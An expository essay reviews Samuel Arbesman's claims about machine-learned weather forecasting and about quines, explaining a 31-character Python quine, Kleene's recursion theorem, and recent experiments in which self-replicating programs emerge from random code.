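Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, using heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had predicted. For WeatherNext 2, a Google model that uses FGN, the figure was 9–17%. A routine statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to about the same level, but the ensemble then predicted records too often.

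In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) looked at temperatures well beyond the old records, also in 2022. Two days ahead, the four machine-learned ensembles they tested scored 18–34% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at the level of the old heat record, and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the data contained only 28 cases of heat that extreme, some perhaps from the same heatwave, and the advantage came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than that of ECMWF's ensemble. Results for wind were mixed, and some temperature rankings changed when the researchers checked the forecasts against a different dataset.

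Single forecasts are harder to rank. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to each model and found that GraphCast and another machine-learned model were the most informative about extremes in most settings. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that all the models' forecasts contain similar information and that the ranking depends largely on how heavily a score penalises misses and false alarms. It now looks unlikely that machine-learned models are generally unable to forecast beyond past records, at least for heat. This may be partly because a record in one place can resemble weather the model has already learned from somewhere else.

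### Prediction and understanding

Meteorologists once had good reasons to think that nobody could forecast the weather by learning from data alone. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, recall an estimate that it would take 10³⁰ years of data, but about forty years of ERA5 data turned out to be enough. This supports "never say never" better than anything Arbesman could cite in 2016, although a physics-based model helped produce ERA5, so the forecasts still relied partly on physical equations.

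But Arbesman offered the weather as a guide to both "predicting and understanding complex systems", and in numerical weather prediction, understanding and prediction had advanced together. Bauer and colleagues give an example from February 2014, when a six-day forecast for Europe went wrong. Researchers traced the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were sparse. When they reran the forecast with that region held close to its true state, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

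Researchers can experiment on a machine-learned weather model even though it has no equations that a meteorologist can read. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one to work backwards from present weather to past weather. It stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Running the physical equations backwards is practically impossible, because small errors grow very rapidly when friction and mixing are reversed. The models they tested also lacked the butterfly effect, the very fast growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described.

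The team traces these oddities to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather has versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Tiny errors in the one-hour version grow much more like those in physics-based models, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also has to take 24 times as many steps, and its mistakes accumulate, so this comparison alone proves little. Experiments with simplified equations, in which the team controlled exactly what the training data contained, support the same explanation. These models apparently forecast well in part because they leave out some of what makes the real atmosphere hard to forecast. If GraphCast does too, the 33 days that Vonich and Hakim found are weak evidence about the atmosphere's own limit.

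Arbesman's other work from 2016 anticipated this kind of success better than his Edge answer did. *Overcomplicated*, which came out that July, argues that even the experts who build many technologies no longer fully understand them. In *Science AMA Series*, a question session with Reddit readers the same month, Arbesman (2016) gave two main reasons. Specialists know their own part of a system, but the parts interact in ways that no single specialist can follow. Systems also grow as people add new parts to old ones. The US tax agency, for example, still used software from the 1960s, and the people who understood such old code might have retired or died. He added that there is little reason for the systems machine learning produces to match the way people think.

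One reader asked how science could continue if researchers could no longer interpret their own models. Arbesman replied that discoveries "we can never fully understand" would become more common, perhaps because scientists had already found most of the simple theories. He was not alarmed, and told another reader that "Understanding is not really a binary situation". People can understand a system partly, find a fault, learn from it and repeat. ECMWF repaired AIFS in much the same way. Its engineers found that the model did badly with the new starting conditions and retrained it, without needing to understand fully how it works.

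Numerical weather prediction is a good example of what *Overcomplicated* describes. Bauer and colleagues mention "vast heritage codes with millions of lines of instructions", and they find it hard to say how much of the progress came from better models, better data assimilation or more observations. Anyone with the right training can read the equations, but no one person could follow the whole program that solves them. The move to machine-learned models therefore reduced an understanding that was already incomplete. This loss still matters, because an explanation helps people judge in advance when a model will stop working, instead of having to wait for it to fail.

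### From weather to organisms and ecosystems

A single success refutes the claim that complex systems are always intractable. Whether it gives hope for another system depends on how closely that system resembles the weather, and weather forecasting has unusual advantages. Physicists know the equations, millions of observations arrive every day, and forecasters can check each forecast against the actual weather within days. Bauer and colleagues call this constant checking "a fundamental advantage over many other scientific disciplines".

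Biologists have no comparable set of equations for organisms. They have not identified all the interactions that produce most patterns, even on animal coats. Machine-learned weather models don't solve equations, but they depend even more on plentiful data and quick feedback. Making a ten-day weather forecast twice a day for forty years gives about 29,000 tests, while a ten-year forecast for a forest can have only four tests that don't overlap in that time. Ecologists could study many forests at once, but forests differ in their species, soil and history, while the same physics applies to air everywhere. Living things also evolve, so the patterns in old data may stop holding.

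Knowing the physics is not enough either. Earthquakes obey known laws, but nobody can measure the stress deep in a fault in enough detail, and large earthquakes are rare. Arbesman's hope is more plausible for the parts of biology that most resemble weather forecasting. In intensive care, for example, monitors take measurements every minute, and doctors learn within hours or days whether a prediction was right.

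## 2017: Programs that print themselves

When Edge asked for a scientific term that more people should know, Arbesman (2017), in *Quines*, chose the quine, a program that prints its own source code. Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, after the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who had studied indirect self-reference. Arbesman compared a living cell with a few lines of code, although a year earlier he had been reluctant to extend the lesson of weather forecasting to living things.

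Arbesman describes a quine as a fixed point, meaning a value that a function returns unchanged. He says quines show that text can be both an instruction and the thing the instruction works on, and that the same idea underlies Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. He also says quines show that reproduction is not confined to biology.

### How a program can print itself

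Arbesman's example of a fixed point is the number 1, which is its own square root. A quine is a fixed point of the programming language, treated as a function that takes a program's text and returns what the program prints. Some functions have no fixed point (adding 1 to a number always changes it), so it isn't obvious that quines exist.

A beginner using the language Python might start with `print('hello')`, which prints only the word hello. To print the whole program, they could put it in quotation marks inside another print command, as in `print("print('hello')")`. But this prints only the old program, and every further attempt adds another layer. No program of this form can work, because its output leaves out the word "print", two brackets and two quotation marks, so it is always at least nine characters shorter than the program. Reading the source file from the disk would work, but programmers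 regard that as cheating.

The solution is to use one piece of text twice. This Python program has 31 characters:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The part before the second semicolon stores the text between the quotation marks under the name `s`. This text is a template for the whole program, with a gap, `%r`, where the template itself belongs. The last part, `print(s%s)`, fills the gap and prints the result. The `%` in `s%s` inserts the value on its right into the template on its left, and here both are `s`. The `r` in `%r` adds quotation marks around the inserted text. Because a single `%` inside a template normally marks a gap, the programmer writes `%%` to get one `%` in the output.

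Python therefore prints `s=`, then the template in quotation marks, then `;print(s%s)`, which together make up the original 31 characters. Python also prints a line break, so the file has to end with one. In many languages, the programmer has to find a way to print a quotation mark without typing one, as LMU's *Quine Programs* explains. Here `%r` adds the quotation marks automatically.

In the expression `s%s`, `s` is literally what Arbesman calls "both operator and operand". Python follows the `s` on the left as a pattern and only copies the `s` on the right as text. His own example, the sentence "This sentence has five words", is less apt because it needs the word "this" to refer to itself. Quining is valuable, as Tychonievich (2012) notes, because it produces self-reference without any word for "this" or "self".

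### Kleene's theorem

The trick is not specific to Python. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved, in essence, that anyone writing a program may assume it has its own source code available as data, a result now called Kleene's recursion theorem. The simplest use of the theorem is a quine, which prints that data.

The theorem can be proved by constructing a program that does a given task on its own text, such as printing it or counting its letters. The construction starts with a program M that accepts any program text *t*, works out the text of "*t* with *t* built in as its input", and does the task on that text. Building M's own text into M as its input gives a new program. This program works out the text of "M with M built in", which is its own text, and does the task on it. In the Python example, the template corresponds to M, and `s%s` inserts the template into itself.

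This construction requires only storing text, inserting one text into another and printing the result. Every general-purpose language can do this, so every one has quines. Another version of the theorem fits Arbesman's first claim. Any algorithm that rewrites programs leaves at least one program's behaviour unchanged, though it may change that program's text.

### Incompleteness and the halting problem

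Gödel's 1931 theorem concerns formal systems, in which mathematicians derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. Gödel gave every formula a number, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about formulas. He then inserted a formula's own number into the formula, much as the quine inserts its template into itself, and obtained a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system".

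Suppose the system proves only true statements. If it proved G, G would be false, so it cannot prove G. G is therefore true, which makes its negation false, so the system cannot prove the negation either. Arbesman correctly says that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved within a given system. He leaves out that the system must be strong enough for basic arithmetic and that a stronger system may be able to prove G.

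Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose such an algorithm, H, existed. Kleene's theorem would then allow a program D that gets its own source code and uses H to check whether D will stop. If H outputs yes, D loops forever. If H outputs no, D stops at once. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

The argument becomes self-referential when D receives its own source code. If D checked some other program and then did the opposite of what that program was predicted to do, there would be no contradiction. Textbooks often avoid Kleene's theorem by giving a program its own text as input. Neither Gödel's proof nor Turing's needs a program that prints itself, so Arbesman is right to claim only that they are related. Despite Turing's result, we can still tell whether many particular programs stop, such as `print('hello')`,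 which clearly does.

### The quine that survives damage

Arbesman's favourite evidence that quines resemble biology is the "radiation hardened" quine, which still prints its complete original text after someone deletes any one character. Endoh and hirekoke (2014) published one in Ruby, *radiation hardened quine*, with a script that deletes a random character so that anyone can test it. The first version contained two copies of the main code. Another programmer, Darren Smith, then wrote a smarter one that repairs itself, and the latest version uses his approach.

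Living things use both methods. Many organisms carry two copies of most genes, and each strand of DNA contains the information needed to rebuild the other. But the quine's protection is narrow. When someone on a cryptography mailing list said it would survive the flip of any bit, Weimer (2016), in *Flip Feng Shui*, changed a 1 in the code to a 3, which flips a single bit, and the program no longer printed the original. Radiation does flip bits in computer memory, and letters in DNA are replaced more often than they are deleted, so deletion, which the quine resists, is the less realistic kind of damage. A later quine in Ruby's code repository restores overwritten characters, using error correction in blocks of 135 characters. It draws fish swimming through its own code, and every frame of the animation is a working program.

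A more fundamental difference is that a hardened quine undoes every deletion it survives, so nothing changes from one generation to the next. Organisms also repair most damage to their DNA, but evolution depends on the changes they fail to repair.

### Von Neumann's automaton

Arbesman concedes that a quine "doesn't quite duplicate itself". It prints its text, but someone has to run the copy. It also relies on an interpreter, a vastly larger program that reads and carries out the code, and it does not copy the interpreter. In this respect a quine is more like a virus, which needs a cell's machinery to reproduce, than like a cell.

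He ends his essay with the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked out by 1948 how a machine could build another like itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, describes a design with three units. One reads a tape and builds whatever machine the tape describes, another copies the tape without interpreting it, and a third coordinates the other two. If the tape describes these three units, they produce a new machine with its own tape. Because the machine copies the tape separately, the description does not have to contain a description of itself, and the design avoids the endless layers that defeat the beginner's quine.

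Von Neumann set aside trivial cases such as the growth of crystals. He wanted machines whose offspring could inherit mutations and eventually perform harder tasks than their parents. Changes to the tape make this possible, because the copying unit passes them on and the building unit carries them out.

The Python quine behaves similarly. Suppose someone adds `#a` to the end of the template, just inside the closing quotation mark. Python ignores anything after a `#` outside quotation marks, so the program still works. The next output has `#a` both in the template and at the end of the program, and so does every later one. If they instead add `#a` only at the end of the program, outside the template, the next output lacks it. Only changes to the description are inherited, which makes quines a better model of heredity than Arbesman claims.

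Self-printing programs are a poor model of construction. In von Neumann's detailed design, the machine lives on a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of a few states. The machine and its tape would have filled about 200,000 squares, and nobody got a version running on a computer until 1995. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that the grid's rules are simple and general, and that the machine includes its own building apparatus. A Python quine, by contrast, gets most of this apparatus from the interpreter. Von Neumann had warned that "by choosing the parts too large" one loses the problem while defining it. An extreme example is the one-character program 1, which makes some calculators display 1.

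### Replicators from random code

Von Neumann did not try to explain how the first self-reproducing machine might arise. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, looked for an answer by filling a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The programs were in a tiny language in which only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In every round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and split the result in two. Nothing rewarded copying, though the language included instructions that copy a single byte.

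In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that overwrote their partners with copies of themselves took over within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole collection, since many copies of one program compress to a much smaller size than random bytes. Takeovers happened in 0.3% of runs lasting 128 epochs, and in 22% when the researchers planted one handwritten replicator at the start. Without random mutation, and with a fixed sequence of pairings, about half of the long runs ended in a takeover. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs interacted and modified themselves, rather than from lucky starting code or random mutation.

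Replicators also appeared in a version of the language Forth, usually within 1,000 epochs, and in code for the Z80, a real microprocessor. They never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the team could write by hand was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes long in a modified version of the language.

Two years later some of the same researchers revised their explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognises individual replicators, including those that die out before they can spread. It runs a program against random partners for five generations and checks how many of its bytes survive. In the paired system, the first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million tested programs. The team then generated programs at random, without any interaction:

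| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in pairs | 5 million |
| Random, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with the byte frequencies that interaction produces | 1.7 million |
| Random, with half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction works better than the crudest random search but worse than slightly improved ones, so its advantage probably came largely from changing the mix of bytes. The number 64 helps because it is the distance between the start of one program and the start of its partner. When Knierim and colleagues also stopped the system from assembling long sequences out of shorter copied ones, replicators still emerged but did not take over. Chance can produce a replicator in this system, but it cannot spread unless programs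 interact.

These experiments support Arbesman's general claim that reproduction can occur outside biology, and they answer part of the objection to quines, since the copies run in later rounds. But the replicators are not quines, because they copy their own bytes straight from memory, which quine writers call cheating, and have no separate description of themselves. They still depend on an interpreter that never changes, as *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes.

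Another experiment, described in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to von Neumann's hope of machines that reproduce and do other work. It started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, divided into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right output for three inputs had a 100% chance of interacting in that round, less a penalty for running slowly. Other programs had a 30% chance. Solving the problem did not copy the program, which still had to evolve a way of copying itself.

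The earliest successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later ones used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This left most of the program free, and the number of solved problems rose. The compact replicators also survived mutations more often, probably because fewer of their bytes mattered. Arbesman, by contrast, linked robustness to redundancy. Programs confined to a single hard problem made no progress, but they succeeded when programs from groups with easier problems occasionally mixed with them.

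Agüera y Arcas goes further than Arbesman. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, adapted from his book, says that DNA is "literally" a program, though it acknowledges that DNA leaves much about how a body works unexplained. The replicator experiments show that copying and selection can work in code, as Arbesman's argument requires, but they don't show that DNA is literally a program or that a cell is a computer.

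### *The Magic of Code*

Arbesman's 2025 book expands his idea of text as an operator. In *The “Why” of Code*, a summary of the book, he describes code as "text that can act" and says it fulfils an old wish to control the world with words, as sorcerers do in stories. American Scientist (2026) quotes his description of software as "spells of crystallized thought". The book is mainly about what code does in the world, whereas the quines he discussed in 2017 act only on their own text and have no practical use.

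Neither that summary nor his interview in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 304* mentions quines. The closest the book comes is a chapter on artificial life, the field to which *Computational Life* belongs. In the interview, Arbesman says the field appeals because it reduces life to its essentials and rebuilds it in a computer to see which features matter. He also discusses code golf, in which programmers write the shortest possible program for a task, and finds the results impressive but nearly unreadable. Many quines are just as hard to read. In the book, Arbesman sides with a classic textbook's rule that programs are for people to read "and only incidentally for machines to execute".

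AI that writes code makes this rule harder to follow. The 2017 answer does not mention AI, but Arbesman now describes people writing software with "AI servants" as the latest stage in a long effort to turn half-formed ideas into code. On The Jim Rutt Show, he welcomed the chance for people who cannot program to make small tools for themselves and their families, but declined to predict where AI would lead. Rutt had almost finished a small project without looking at the code, and thought he might be horrified when he did. Code that nobody has read can still run, but nobody has learned from it how it works, whereas a patient reader can check the 31-character quine by hand until it no longer seems magical.
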